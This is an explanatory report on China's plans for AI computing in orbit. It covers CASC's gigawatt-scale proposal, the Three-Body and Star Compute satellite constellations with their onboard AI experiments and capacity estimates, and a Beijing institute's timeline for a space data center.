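# China's plan for AI data centers in orbit: what was announced, what it requires and how far it has got

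## What China's main space contractor announced in January 2026

On 29 January 2026, the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), the state-owned company that is China's main space contractor, proposed building data centers in orbit at a scale that only the largest computing sites on the ground approach today. They are one of several new fields CASC wants to develop between 2026 and 2030. The whole proposal is one sentence in Chinese, and it drew attention abroad for the term "gigawatt-level". A gigawatt is one billion watts, far more than any satellite operator has ever run in space.

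### Background

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that store and process data for people elsewhere. The computers turn electricity into heat, which the operator has to remove as fast as they produce it. Artificial intelligence has increased the demand for power. Training an AI model, which means making it from data, can occupy many thousands of chips for months, and running the finished model, called inference, uses electricity every time somebody uses it.

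China's data centers used 196 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 18.1% more than the year before, according to figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, cited in *人工智能与太空算力双向奔赴* (杨, 2026). The academy expects them to use 500 to 700 billion in 2030. Worldwide, data centers will use almost as much electricity in 2030 as all of Japan, according to International Energy Agency data cited by 周 (2026), a reporter for the state news agency Xinhua.

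CASC's gigawatt, running continuously for a year, would come to about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours. That is less than a twentieth of what Chinese data centers used in 2025, and roughly 2 to 3% of the growth the academy expects by 2030. Even if CASC completed the full gigawatt on time, China would still have to build nearly all of its new computing power on the ground.

Orbit is attractive for data centers because a solar panel in the right orbit has no clouds above it, almost no night, and no need for land or a grid connection. Most proposals concern low Earth orbit, which extends to about 2,000 km above the ground. A satellite there circles the planet in roughly an hour and a half to two hours. Rockets reach low Earth orbit more easily than higher orbits, and signals travel between the satellite and the ground in a few thousandths of a second, but a satellite so low soon passes out of sight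 of any one ground station.

The January announcement came from a company, but a foreign reader can easily mistake a company's programme for the national plan, because state companies draw up their own programmes for the same five years and call the period by the same name. China's current national five-year plan, the fifteenth, sets the state's economic and social priorities for 2026 to 2030. According to its opening lines, the *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要* (2026) is meant to set out national strategic intent, fix the government's priorities and guide the conduct of companies and other bodies.

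### The occasion and the wording

CASC spoke at an industry conference in Shanghai. It hosted the event with the Chinese Society of Astronautics, under the guidance of the national space agency and the commission that supervises state-owned firms, according to GMT Eight's *China To Expand “Space+” Future Industries* (2026). The more than 400 attendees included ministry officials, private space companies and financial institutions. CASC holds the title of "chain leader" (链长) for the commercial space industry, a role that HFW's *China's space economy finds its centre of gravity* describes as overseeing the integration of commercial space companies into a centralised framework. So CASC was addressing the suppliers and financiers it has the job of rallying, rather than issuing a tender.

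CASC presented a wider strategy there, codenamed "155" and built around five projects. Seetao's *China's commercial aerospace implements 155 strategy to promote industrial chain upgrading* (2026) describes one project for rockets and another for new kinds of satellite, including "computing power satellites". Xinhua's *我国将布局更多“太空+”未来产业* (2026) places the gigawatt proposal in a separate project for cultivating "future industries", alongside space tourism, asteroid mining and orbital traffic management. CASC thus grouped the proposal with its most distant ambitions, apart from ordinary computing satellites.

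The state broadcaster CCTV carried the text the same day in *太空旅游、资源开发……中国商业将开发更多“太空+”场景* (崔 and 吴, 2026). The text uses the verb 谋划推动, "plan and promote", for all four new fields. This wording is weak, because 谋划 means thinking a scheme through before there is a project. In Xinhua's version, CASC will "carry out" (实施) its five projects but only "plan and promote" the four fields inside this one. The sentence on computing then begins with an unqualified "build" (建设), which on its own suggests a firmer promise than "plan and promote" supports.

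CASC plans to build 吉瓦级太空数智基础设施, "gigawatt-level space digital-intelligence infrastructure". The suffix 级, "level" or "class", indicates an order of magnitude. The power figure is a much better guide to the size of the solar panels and radiators than to the amount of computing, which also depends on the chips. CASC did not specify whether the gigawatt is the power the panels produce or the power the computers receive, which can be considerably less because a satellite also has to charge its batteries and run other equipment. It also did not specify whether the figure applies to a single installation or to a whole fleet combined.

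The sentence does not use the usual Chinese terms for "data center" or "artificial intelligence", which came from the international coverage. Reuters reported the announcement under the headline *China plans space-based AI data centres, challenging Musk's SpaceX ambitions* (Chen, 2026), while CTV News headlined its report on the same statement *China vows to develop space tourism, explore deep space*. The reference to AI data centers is Chen's interpretation, though a fair one, since it is hard to think what else would draw a gigawatt.

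CASC also described a "new space architecture" that unites cloud, edge and terminal (云、边、端). In computing on the ground, the cloud is a large shared pool of computers in a few places, the edge is a set of smaller computers close to where the data arise, and a terminal is an end device, such as a camera or a telephone. CASC did not explain what these layers would be in orbit. Plausibly, the terminal would be a camera satellite, the edge would be a modest computer on board or on a neighboring satellite, and the cloud would be a cluster of large computing satellites. If the camera photographed a forest, the edge computer could discard the cloudy images and flag a possible smoke plume, and the cluster could compare the plume with wind and terrain data to predict where the fire would spread.

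Those layers differ greatly in difficulty. In *太空算力，将数据中心搬上天* (2026), an article in the party newspaper People's Daily, 郭亮, an engineer at the same state institute that counts data-center power, divides space computing into stages. First, single satellites process their own images, which requires radiation-tolerant chips and a way to cool them in a vacuum. Satellites then share work over fast links, which requires laser communication and a common network protocol and operating system. Operators place large dedicated computing nodes in orbit only in the last stage, which 郭亮 says requires launching extremely heavy loads and assembling and maintaining equipment in orbit. CASC's edge layer corresponds to the first stage, while its cloud layer, where almost all of a gigawatt would have to go, belongs to the last.

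In the next clause, CASC promises the "deep integration" of computing power, storage and transmission (算力、存力、运力). Here 运力 means the capacity to move data, though in Chinese spaceflight it commonly means the lifting capacity of rockets. He Baohong (何宝宏), the chief engineer of the state institute, defined space computing for People's Daily (人民日报) as infrastructure that combines these same three capacities through computers, storage systems and fast data links in orbit. CASC's clause restates the industry's working definition of space computing and sets no target for any of the three.

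### Three ways to divide the work

The sentence ends with three uses that the infrastructure should support, each written as a four-character phrase. The phrases are easier to understand by comparison with 天数地算 (literally "sky data, ground computing"), the arrangement that satellite operators have used for decades. The table compares that arrangement with the three that CASC named. CASC gave no examples, so the ones in the table are only illustrations.

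| Phrase | Source of the data | Place of the computing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 天数地算 (the older arrangement) | Space | Ground | A satellite sends down every picture of a forest and analysts look for fires |
| 天数天算 | Space | Space | The satellite finds the fire and sends down its position |
| 地数天算 | Ground | Space | A user sends a question up to an AI model that runs on satellites |
| 天地同算 | Either | Both | Satellites sort the pictures and a ground data center runs the larger forecast |

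Processing data in orbit eases a bottleneck, which is the limited time satellites have to send data to the ground. A satellite company's deputy general manager told a conference in 2025 that a satellite in low Earth orbit typically gets four to eight contacts a day with its ground stations, each lasting five to ten minutes (杨, 2025, *从“天数地算”到“天数天算” 算力新基建启航太空新时代*). That leaves 20 to 80 minutes a day to send everything down. A satellite that sends conclusions instead of raw images needs much less of that time. 王尚广, who heads the computer school at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told 人民日报 that processing on board had cut the delay from several hours to a few minutes on the university team's satellites.

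Processing ground data in space is harder to justify, because the data start on the ground, where there are already data centers and cables, and the results have to come back there. It has worked on a small scale. In 2026 the satellite company ADA Space and Shanghai Jiao Tong University had a person on the ground give an instruction in ordinary language, sent it to an AI model running on satellites, and used the model's output to steer a robot on Earth. The trial didn't show why the processing should be done in orbit. For most users, the only good reason would be if power turned out to be cheaper or easier to get there.

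This second mode is the one that would need a gigawatt. Observation satellites can do useful work on board with very little power, and their pictures alone seem unlikely to occupy a computing system as large as the biggest on Earth. If CASC is serious about the gigawatt figure, it plans to sell computing to people on the ground.

English readers could hardly have seen this, because the translations did not preserve all three phrases. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English-language service, condensed them to space-based data processing and "Earth-space collaborative computing", which does not list the processing of Earth data in space separately. Chen mentioned only that mode. *Potential Space Data Centers Attracts Interest From State and Commercial Enterprises* (2026), an article in the newsletter China in Space, gave three phrases but omitted the processing of space data in space.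 Its second phrase, "terrestrial computing with space-based data", instead describes the existing arrangement that CASC wants to move beyond. The newsletter's writer did ask readers to send corrections. The Chinese sentence covers both smarter observation satellites and a rival to American AI companies' data centers, but English readers were told of one or the other, depending on the outlet.

The last phrase in CASC's list, joint processing, means that space and ground would share the work, but it doesn't specify how much should eventually move to orbit. He Baohong (何宝宏) described a different end point in *People's Daily*, a future in which space does most of the computing (天基主算). *Seizing strategic high ground of space computing power*, a policy paper in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*, is further from that vision than CASC's list and concludes that the core value of space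 computing does not lie in replacing ground data centers. If that view prevails among Chinese planners, there will be much less reason to build at gigawatt scale in orbit.

### What CASC left out

The statement gives no budget, orbit, number of satellites or dated milestone. It names no customer and does not say which of CASC's many subsidiaries would be the builder. The only time given is the plan period as a whole, and in the Chinese text that phrase applies to "plan and promote", so CASC could meet its literal commitment by the end of 2030 with designs alone. The item on space tourism also lacks dates, but it is more definite because it sets out a sequence of steps, which the computing item does not. CASC lists vehicles, test flights without and then with people, a system for running the business and regular suborbital flights, with orbital tourism to follow gradually.

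SpaceNews' *China eyes space resources, space tourism and on-orbit digital infrastructure* (2026) took the statements as a sign of "broad strategic intent rather than confirmed funding and schedules", while noting that they fit the government's wider support for commercial space and AI. HFW's lawyers, by contrast, wrote that CASC "commits" to its goals by 2030. The Chinese wording supports SpaceNews' reading. Even in HFW's list, the computing commitment is to enable data processing in orbit, which Chinese satellites already do and which is a far smaller goal than gigawatt-scale infrastructure.

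Later statements suggest that the plan's details were still undecided, not just awaiting publication. Chinese state companies may often announce a direction first and publish the numbers once ministries have agreed on them, and in February China in Space told its readers that satellite numbers and orbits would follow within weeks. But in April, CCPIT's *Nation to advance space computing industry amid global race for tech edge* (2026) reported that the industry regulator's policies for the sector were still to come. In July, the academician 陆建华 of Tsinghua University told 人民日报 that there was a consensus on doing space computing, but that how to do it was still being explored.

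CASC can disclose much more about a specific project than it did about its gigawatt plan. In September 2026, it and Zhejiang province presented Lingjing (灵境), a constellation of Earth-observation satellites with AI on board. *立足“人工智能＋航天”，规划实现千星在轨* (2026), a report in the provincial newspaper 浙江日报, gives a total investment of about 30 billion yuan, a target of 1,000 satellites and a first launch of nine in the first half of 2027. Lingjing is a different undertaking, and its satellites mainly process their own observations.

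### The December document and the national plan

Commentators often merge the January statement with a firmer version of the goal, which sets a date for the result. Chen's Reuters report refers to a CASC policy document from December 2025 that foresees "gigawatt-class" solar-powered hubs in orbit and an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030. Chen does not give the document's title and quotes only a few words of it. The trade press repeated the news within days, as in Developing Telecoms' *China plans to launch space data centres over next five years*, which relies on Reuters for the January statement. The evidence for a finished Space Cloud by 2030 is therefore much thinner than the evidence for the January sentence, which several state outlets printed in nearly the same words.

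The name can also cause confusion. In May 2026, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and more than 100 partners launched an initiative to build a "Space Cloud" ecosystem, according to the academy's computer network center, a co-founder (CNIC, 2026). That is a separate effort by other organisations, so its progress would not count as progress on CASC's hubs.

Chen also reported that the December document makes combining solar power in space with AI computing "a core pillar" of the coming five-year plan. The national plan was still a draft then, and the legislature adopted it in March 2026. CGTN (2026) summarized the adopted plan's provisions on space: mass-produced satellites with stronger power systems and a universal "smart brain", reusable rockets, a national constellation for satellite internet, and missions to the Moon, Mars and beyond. The summary includes neither data centers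 in orbit nor any figure in gigawatts.

That absence is only weak evidence that the full text omits space computing. The *第十五个五年规划纲要* has separate chapters on emerging and future industries and on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, and either could include a line on space computing that a summary of the space programme would leave out. The absence is stronger evidence that orbital AI computing is not a pillar of the plan, because the state broadcaster would probably have mentioned it if it were. On this evidence, the gigawatt is CASC's goal and is compatible with national policy, but nobody has shown that it is a national target.

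The link to satellites already in orbit also came from outside CASC. CCTV, Xinhua and CGTN do not mention the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a network that Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, began with 12 satellites launched in May 2025. In the trade press, MEA Tech Watch's *China plans to launch space data centres over next five years* connected the two, saying that Zhejiang Lab had "already taken early steps toward this vision". The newsletter China in Space treated them separately and called CASC's the "most unknown plan" of those it surveyed. Treating them separately is more accurate, because CASC has not described the Three-Body satellites as the first part of its gigawatt project, though it may well use the experience they give Chinese engineers.

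### What would count as success

CASC set no milestones, so anyone judging the plan has to choose some. The lowest reasonable standard is a working demonstration, in which CASC or a partner building for it would fly a satellite built mainly to do computing for users, spend weeks running work sent up from the ground, and publish how much power the computers drew. A brief trial such as the robot experiment doesn't meet this standard, because a satellite can answer a few questions without having to shed much heat.

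A paid service is a different test. It requires a customer with no stake in the project to buy computing in orbit at an agreed price and keep buying after the trial ends. A company could pass with only a few kilowatts of power by selling quick answers from satellite pictures. That would be a real business, but it would show little about whether data centers on the ground could be moved into space.

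CASC's target is a full gigawatt. The strictest and clearest way to measure this is to count only the power that computers in orbit draw at the same moment, excluding what the solar panels produce for other purposes. This makes the figure directly comparable with data centers on the ground. To reach it, CASC would need 10,000 satellites if each supplied its computers with 100 kilowatts, or 1,000 if each supplied a megawatt.

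## The computing satellites already in orbit

The satellites that commentators cite as the start of CASC's plan belong to the programmes of two other organisations, Zhejiang Lab and ADA Space, a private company in Chengdu. By mid-October 2026 those programmes had put 22 computing satellites into orbit, not counting a few test satellites that ADA Space flew earlier. Twelve of the 22 count towards both programmes, so press reports often confuse the two programmes' owners, targets and deadlines.

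### The first twelve satellites

A Long March 2D rocket carried the twelve satellites into orbit from the Jiuquan launch site in northwest China on 14 May 2025. CASC's only known part in the project is that one of its subsidiaries builds the rocket. ADA Space built the satellites, and Zhejiang Lab provided their computers and the equipment that connects them, according to Zhao's CGTN report *From Earth to orbit*. The lab neither makes nor owns satellites. *活力中国调研行｜把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* (戴, 2026) describes it as the organiser of a group of companies, universities and institutes that got from approval to launch in nine months. The name Three-Body refers to Newton's problem of three bodies that pull on one another. In Science and Technology Daily's *'Three-Body Computing Constellation' Conquers Limits* (2025), the lab's director, Wang Jian (王坚), explained the name by applying the problem to the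 project's partners.

The fastest of the satellites can perform 744 trillion operations per second (744 TOPS). An operation here is one addition or multiplication, and running an AI model consists mostly of these. Together the twelve satellites can perform 5 quadrillion operations per second (5 POPS) and store 30 terabytes of data, according to 何 and 盛 (2025). Yicai Global's *China Launches Satellite Group to Boost Space Computing Power, Xinhua Reports* gave 744 TOPS as the speed of every satellite, but that would total 8.9 POPS. The Chinese reports give 744 TOPS as the maximum for a single satellite, and a total of 5 POPS implies an average of about 420 TOPS.

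The satellites were launched with an AI model that interprets pictures of the Earth. It has 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A second model of the same size sorts astronomical signals. In February 2026, *三体计算星座实现星间组网突破 十个AI模型完成在轨验证* described the two as the largest models running in orbit (江 and 陈, 2026). The largest openly published models on the ground have about a trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. 江 and 陈 also wrote that the constellation could support a model of up to 140 billion parameters, but they reported no attempt to run one.

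Engineers can change the models after launch. Ten models and applications were working in February 2026, six of which the lab had sent up by radio. By July twenty were working, and Guangming Daily's *太空互联网离我们还有多远？* (2026) reported that the lab could install or update one within two days. This is quick given that each satellite is in contact with the ground only for short periods.

Connecting the satellites has been slower. All twelve fly in a single orbital plane, and the lab presented them as the first constellation in which a whole orbit of satellites would link up. 江 and 陈 reported links among six in February 2026. In late September, Guangming Daily still reported six linked satellites, three of them sharing work. The February article also says that all the computing nodes in orbit run in coordination, which probably means that one operating system schedules them all, not that each satellite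 passes data to the other eleven.

### Two programmes that share a launch

The twelve satellites launched in May 2025 were the first for two programmes (unwire.hk, 2025). Zhejiang Lab counts them as the start of its Three-Body Computing Constellation, while ADA Space counts them as the first group of Star Compute (星算), its own plan for a much larger network. China in Space's *ADA Space Eyes Launching 2,800 AI Satellites* described the lab and the company as working together towards one constellation of 2,800, and the newsletter later referred to "ADA Space's Three-Body Computing Constellation". The programmes have since added satellites separately.

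| | Three-Body Computing Constellation | Star Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Zhejiang Lab, a non-profit research institute | ADA Space, a private company |
| In orbit by mid-October 2026 | 14: the shared twelve and two from July 2026 | 20: the shared twelve and eight from October 2026 |
| Target for the full network | About 1,000 satellites by around 2032 | 2,800 satellites before 2035, of which about 1,000 before 2030 |
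| Computing power when complete | 1,000 POPS | 100,000 petaflops for inference and 1 million for training |

Translation has added to the confusion. The lab's Chinese phrase 千星规模 means "on the scale of a thousand satellites", but several English reports, including China Daily's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025), translated it as "thousands". CGTN put the finished network's speed at 100 quintillion operations per second, a hundred times too high. The Chinese figure is 百亿亿, a hundred times ten quadrillion, or one quintillion (1,000 POPS). Star Compute promises a thousand satellites before 2030 (2030年前) in its Chinese roadmap, but China Daily's *Chengdu firm sets up large computing model in space* (2026) gives the date as "by 2030", which readers can take as a year later.

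Of Star Compute's 2,800 planned satellites, 2,400 are for inference and 400 for training. ADA Space wants to place them 500 to 1,000 km up. Some would fly in dawn-dusk orbits, which follow the line between day and night and so stay in sunlight almost all the time. Others would fly closer to the equator. Wang Yabo (王亚波), an executive vice president of the company, presented the roadmap in January 2026. *全球首次!通用大模型太空在轨部署成功* (管, 2026) reports that more than 95% of the first thousand satellites would do inference, and that the intended users are machines such as self-driving vehicles, drones and robots.

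Zhejiang Lab is far behind its near-term schedule. In May 2025 it told Science and Technology Daily that it would have more than 50 satellites in orbit that year and about 100 by 2027, but it ended the year with twelve. At a congress in Sydney that October, its researchers spoke of about 100 in roughly three years and 1,000 over ten, according to China in Space's *Chinese Firms Announce Space Access Initiative, Detail Computing Constellation*. In July 2026 Wang Jian gave a date of around 2032 for the full thousand, about three years earlier than his colleagues' timeline implied.

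The lab's partners added two experimental satellites on 24 July 2026. One is a weather satellite. The other, which the partners call Yunjian Muxi (云尖沐曦号), carries a Chinese-made graphics processor and an AI model that manages the satellite. If the camera finds too much cloud, the model can stop the task and plan another attempt. Previously, an operator on the ground had to see the spoiled picture first. Zhejiang Online's *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网* (2026) counts these two satellites as additions to the constellation, while Yicai Global's *China Launches Three Test Satellites for Space-Based AI Computing* lists three test satellites on the same rocket. Only Yunjian Muxi is on both lists, and Yicai's other two belong to different projects.

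ADA Space's eight satellites followed on 14 October. They are the first batch of Star Compute's second group, according to *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network* (Deng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The company plans to use them to train AI models in orbit and to test laser links and a 10-kilowatt-class cooling system. In January it had promised to launch its second and third groups during 2026.

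To have 1,000 satellites in orbit before 2030, ADA Space would need to launch about 25 a month from mid-October 2026. It launched 20 in the seventeen months before that. The company aims to have its first 100 in orbit by 2028, which would leave about 900 for the remaining year or two. Zhejiang Lab would need to launch about 13 a month until the end of 2032 to meet its target.

### Experiments on data from space

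Zhejiang Lab has mostly used the satellites to process their own observations. Wang Jian gave the example of solar observation, where a satellite may collect 500 gigabytes of data a day but be able to send only 20 to Earth, according to unwire.hk.

In an early test in November 2025, the satellites surveyed 189 square kilometers of a city in northwest China under heavy snow, and the 8-billion-parameter model identified bridges and sports grounds. 江 and 陈 date the test to 10 November 2024, but none of the twelve satellites had launched by then, and CGTN correctly gives the year as 2025. Neither source gives the number of structures the model found or missed. The test shows that a large model can run on the satellites and produce sensible answers, but it provides little evidence of how reliable those answers are.

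Two days later, the satellites detected a fire while taking routine pictures of northwest China. A model that looks for anomalies on the ground flagged one picture, classified the fire as probable straw burning, and marked the flames and the extent of the smoke. Li Chao (李超), the constellation's technical chief, showed the result to China Youth Daily's reporters for *科学发现的“摘星时代”正在到来* (2026). The lab files the case under wildfire monitoring, although straw burning is usually a farmer clearing a field. Of the experiments with Earth images, this one comes closest to useful work because the satellites found the fire during ordinary operation. A working service would have to warn somebody in time, but neither China Youth Daily nor 戴 gives the delay between picture and result or mentions a fire brigade.

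In a test on 6 February 2026, three satellites worked together to map water. An instrument collected the data, an onboard computer prepared them, a link carried them between satellites, a model analysed them, and the result was sent to the ground. The model extracted the main bodies of water even though ice covered them, which makes water harder to tell from its surroundings. The lab says the test verified the whole chain, and it has good grounds for saying so. But one satellite could probably have mapped the water alone, and nobody has published a comparison of speed or accuracy with and without the other two. The method it demonstrated would matter more for jobs too large for a single satellite.

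The best case for computing on board comes from astronomy. Two of the twelve satellites carry X-ray detectors that watch for gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes of high-energy radiation from distant explosions. Other telescopes have to turn towards a burst quickly, before its afterglow fades. The model sorts the signals in orbit and sends down only the results, which cuts the data from several hundred megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes and the processing time from hours to seconds, according to 江 and 陈. They also report that it identifies 99% of events correctly, but they don't say how many bursts it had processed or who checked the results, so the percentage could rest on a small sample or on simulated signals. Even so, this work is useful in a way that most of the other experiments are not, because the detectors produce data every day, scientists want the results, and a delay would make them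 less valuable.

The weather satellite launched in July may eventually do something similar. It carries three forecasting models, two from Fudan University and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science and one from a company in Hangzhou. The satellite is supposed to turn its own measurements into a forecast and send down only the forecast, which would take minutes instead of the usual hours. A project leader told Zhejiang Online on launch day that the satellite could "in theory" (理论上) deliver a forecast each time it passed over China. By late September Guangming Daily was describing the faster process as already achieved, but it gave no forecast and no comparison with the weather that followed.

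Tomorrow's weather in a city depends on air that is hundreds or thousands of kilometers away today, but one satellite observes only the strip beneath it. Without data from elsewhere, it could make only short forecasts of local storms. Those may be enough for flood warnings and power grids, which are among the uses the lab's partners have in mind.

### Experiments on requests from the ground

ADA Space has concentrated on the harder task of processing work sent up from the ground. In November 2025 the company uploaded Qwen3, a general-purpose language model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, to the first twelve satellites. Operators then sent questions to the model, which answered them in orbit and returned the answers in less than two minutes, according to Wang Yabo, who announced the result at a seminar in January 2026. He said it was the first time anyone had uploaded a general-purpose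 model to a satellite already in operation.

The model was probably small. 管 does not give its size, but 江 and 陈 list a Qwen model of 600 million parameters among those that the operators uploaded to the same satellites, and Qwen3 comes in a version of that size. A recent phone can run a model that small. Two minutes is also a long wait for an answer that a data center on the ground returns in seconds. But the upload shows that an operator can replace a satellite's software with something its builders had not planned for, an ability that a commercial service would need.

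In the robot trial with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reported in March 2026, a language model in orbit directed two robots on Earth, one humanoid and one four-legged. The spoken commands went through OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by calling on a language model). China in Space's *AI Constellation Successfully Tasks Robots on Earth From Orbit* (2026), which relies on Chinese press reports, states that the engineers had fitted the robots with stronger antennas to pick up the satellite signals. The promised advantage is that such robots could work where there is no ground network, but an ordinary communications satellite could also connect them to a model running in a data center on Earth.

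In April ADA Space announced that its system for controlling machines on the ground from orbit had passed 19 technical tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology conducted them, making this the only experiment in the series whose result was checked by an outside body. Deng repeats the announcement without saying what the tests measured or what counted as a pass. The academy is also less independent than a testing laboratory would normally be. It organised the seminar at which Wang Yabo presented the company's roadmap, and its engineers are among the most frequent advocates of space computing in the Chinese press. A pass probably means that the system functioned as described, but it doesn't show whether the service is fast, cheap or dependable enough for customers to buy.

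None of this yet amounts to the weeks-long working demonstration that would be a fair first test of CASC's plan. Wang Jian told reporters in July 2026 that there is no hurry to settle what the constellation is for, since nobody foresaw washing machines and refrigerators when electricity was new. A research institute with public money may be able to wait, but ADA Space, which has applied to sell shares in Hong Kong, will need customers before such unforeseen uses appear. It plans to offer commercial computing services from 2028, according to The Bamboo Works' *Riding on the space fever, Adaspace eyes Hong Kong listing*.

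### What five POPS amounts to

Zhao wrote that the constellation's 5 POPS were comparable to some of the world's top supercomputers, "depending on the type of calculations involved". That condition matters a great deal because a chip can do many more operations per second on numbers stored in fewer binary digits, or bits. Supercomputer rankings measure speed on 64-bit numbers because physics simulations need them. AI models can use much less precise numbers, and makers of AI chips usually advertise their speed at 8 bits or fewer.

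Zhejiang Lab and ADA Space quote their figures without stating the precision. The *Glossary of Technical Terms* in ADA Space's Hong Kong application defines a POPS only as one quadrillion operations per second. The figures most plausibly refer to eight-bit operations, because engineers normally rate small AI computers for satellites at that precision.

On that assumption, the twelve satellites together have the computing power of two or three H100s, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022 and has since replaced with faster ones. Nvidia's specification for the standard server version gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic in specially prepared models. Without it, the "dense" figure is half that, or 1,979 trillion. The satellites' five POPS (5,000 trillion operations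 per second) is about 2.5 times the dense figure. At 700 watts each, 2.5 chips would draw about 1.8 kilowatts, less than many electric kettles.

By the same calculation, the finished Three-Body constellation's 1,000 POPS would equal the output of about 505 chips. Those chips would draw about 350 kilowatts on their own, or about 650 kilowatts in Nvidia's eight-chip servers, which each use up to 10.2 kilowatts for processors, memory and fans. The constellation's thousand satellites, due for completion in 2032, would therefore have about as much computing power as a modest room in a data center on Earth.

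Depending on how the satellites' figures were calculated, 5 POPS could equal anywhere from one to five H100s. If the figures refer to 16-bit numbers, 5 POPS equals about five H100s, and the 1,000-POPS target would take roughly 1.3 megawatts including the servers. If they assume sparsity, 5 POPS equals little more than one H100. The 744 TOPS figure hints at the lower value because it is exactly three times 248 TOPS, which is Nvidia's rating, with sparsity, for a rugged industrial version of its small Jetson AGX Orin computer. This may be a coincidence, as neither builder has published which chip it uses.

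The eight satellites launched in October may have added 80 POPS of computing capacity, sixteen times that of the first twelve. This assumes that each carries a 10 POPS computer, the minimum ADA Space had planned for its 2026 satellites. Deng mentions only "high-performance computing payloads", so the figure is a guess. Even with that addition, the two programmes' satellites would together match only about 43 H100 chips, which draw some 30 kilowatts.

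### How far this is a base for a gigawatt

CASC's target of one gigawatt is more than 30,000 times that optimistic figure, and more than 500,000 times the power the first twelve satellites need, based on the H100 comparison. The full Three-Body constellation would supply 650 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the target, and would be finished two years after CASC's plan period ends.

On paper, Star Compute would need power on the same order of magnitude as CASC's gigawatt. Its goal of 100,000 petaflops for inference and 1 million for training corresponds to more than 550,000 H100 chips, if the company counts its petaflops in dense 8-bit operations. Those chips would draw about 390 megawatts, or 700 with the rest of their servers, though newer chips would need less power for the same work. Nearly all of this power would be used by the 400 training satellites, which are due last. The 950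 or so inference satellites that ADA Space wants before 2030 would draw roughly 14 megawatts, at about 15 kilowatts each.

The existing satellites help most with software and organisation. Their operators have learned to replace AI models in orbit, schedule work across several satellites, and give satellites and ground stations internet-style addresses. A larger system would need all of these. The lab has also shown that a group of private companies and universities can build such satellites quickly. CASC could hire or copy the same suppliers.

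The satellites offer much less experience with power and heat, which increase with every added chip. Satellite builders already know how to cool a few hundred watts of computing on one satellite, but CASC would need tens or hundreds of kilowatts per satellite unless it launched millions of them. 江 and 陈's account of the first nine months of testing doesn't include the computers' power draw or failure rate, which an engineer planning a larger system would probably ask for first. ADA Space designs its satellites to last three to five years, so the first twelve will reach the end of their design life between 2028 and 2030 and will need replacing before they can form part of a larger system.

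The jump is largest for the training satellites. If Star Compute's training target were divided among 400 of them, each would do the work of about 1,260 H100 chips, which would produce nearly 900 kilowatts of heat. The cooling system that ADA Space launched for testing in October is in the 10-kilowatt class.

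## Who would build the larger facilities, and with what money

A research institute in Beijing has the most detailed Chinese plan for a gigawatt-scale data center in orbit. It expects to finish the data center in 2035, five years after CASC's plan period ends. Universities and start-ups elsewhere also have projects, mostly for networks of much smaller satellites. The names are easy to confuse because three of the organisations use the word Tiansuan (天算, "sky computing").

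| Project | Led by | Final goal | In orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing space data center | Beijing Astro-future Institute of Space Technology, with the company Orbital Chenguang | Gigawatt-scale facilities by 2035 | One test satellite |
| Zhongke Tiansuan's "Tiansuan project" | Zhongke Tiansuan (Comospace), a start-up | 10,000 graphics processors by 2030 | A computer aboard a Jilin-1 satellite |
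| Xingshu | Fudan University and Shanghai Xingshu Tiansuan Space Technology | About 1,000 satellites | No confirmed launch |
| Tiansuan constellation | Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | 300 satellites | 8 or 16, depending on the count |

### The Beijing plan

Two Beijing city bodies, the science and technology commission and the administration of the Zhongguancun technology park, announced the plan on 27 November 2025. The Astro-future Institute coordinates a consortium of 24 companies and research groups, according to TechRepublic's *China Startup Secures $8.4B in Credit Lines for Orbital Data Center Push* (2026). The institute's director, Zhang Shancong (张善从), is also chief scientist of the company raising the money. The company's Chinese name is 轨道辰光, which English reports give as Orbital Chenguang, Orbital Twilight or Orbit Twilight.

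The satellites would fly in a dawn-dusk orbit 700 to 800 km up. Rockets would carry up modules, which would dock with one another to form a larger facility. *Beijing Institute to Build China’s First Space Computing Center* (Tang, 2025) describes three parts to the system: the computing satellites, a relay network that passes on their data, and ground control. Zhang wants the finished hub to train and run very large language models. That means selling computing to people on the ground, the same use that would justify CASC's gigawatt.

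The work has three stages. From 2025 to 2027, the institute will test ways to power and cool computers in orbit, with trial computing and relay satellites. From 2028 to 2030, it will try to cut the cost of computing in space to about the cost on the ground. Yang and Wang (2025) reported in *Beijing institute plans to build space data centers*, for China Daily, that it will build the large facilities only in the last stage, from 2031 to 2035. Tang gives each of the first two stages its own constellation, and TechRepublic describes the second stage as linking orbital computers with networks on the ground. These accounts are compatible. The cost target is by far the hardest part of the second stage, and the institute would have little reason to begin the third without meeting it.

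Tang's article also helps explain why readers may expect the facility by 2030. According to its opening sentence, the institute will build a space computing center "within the next five years", but the schedule further down starts mass production and assembly in 2031 and ends in 2035. The earlier date can only refer to the smaller constellations.

The Beijing institute has a consortium, the backing of a city government and a published sequence of steps, yet it does not expect to start assembling a large facility until after CASC's period for reaching a gigawatt has ended. CASC is a far bigger organisation and could move faster, but it has published no comparable sequence. It would have to go from nothing to a gigawatt in the years that the institute has set aside for tests and cost reduction.

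### One gigawatt, sixteen, or a few megawatts

Reports of the plan's size differ by a factor of more than a thousand. On the day of the announcement, Yang and Wang gave the largest figure, an estimated 16 gigawatts across 16 centers. A day later, Tang reported that Zhang had described a "gigawatt-level" hub. In early December, Xinhua's *Chinese tech firms race to build AI computing capabilities in space* gave a capacity of more than one gigawatt but, a few paragraphs later, called the same project "megawatt-scale".

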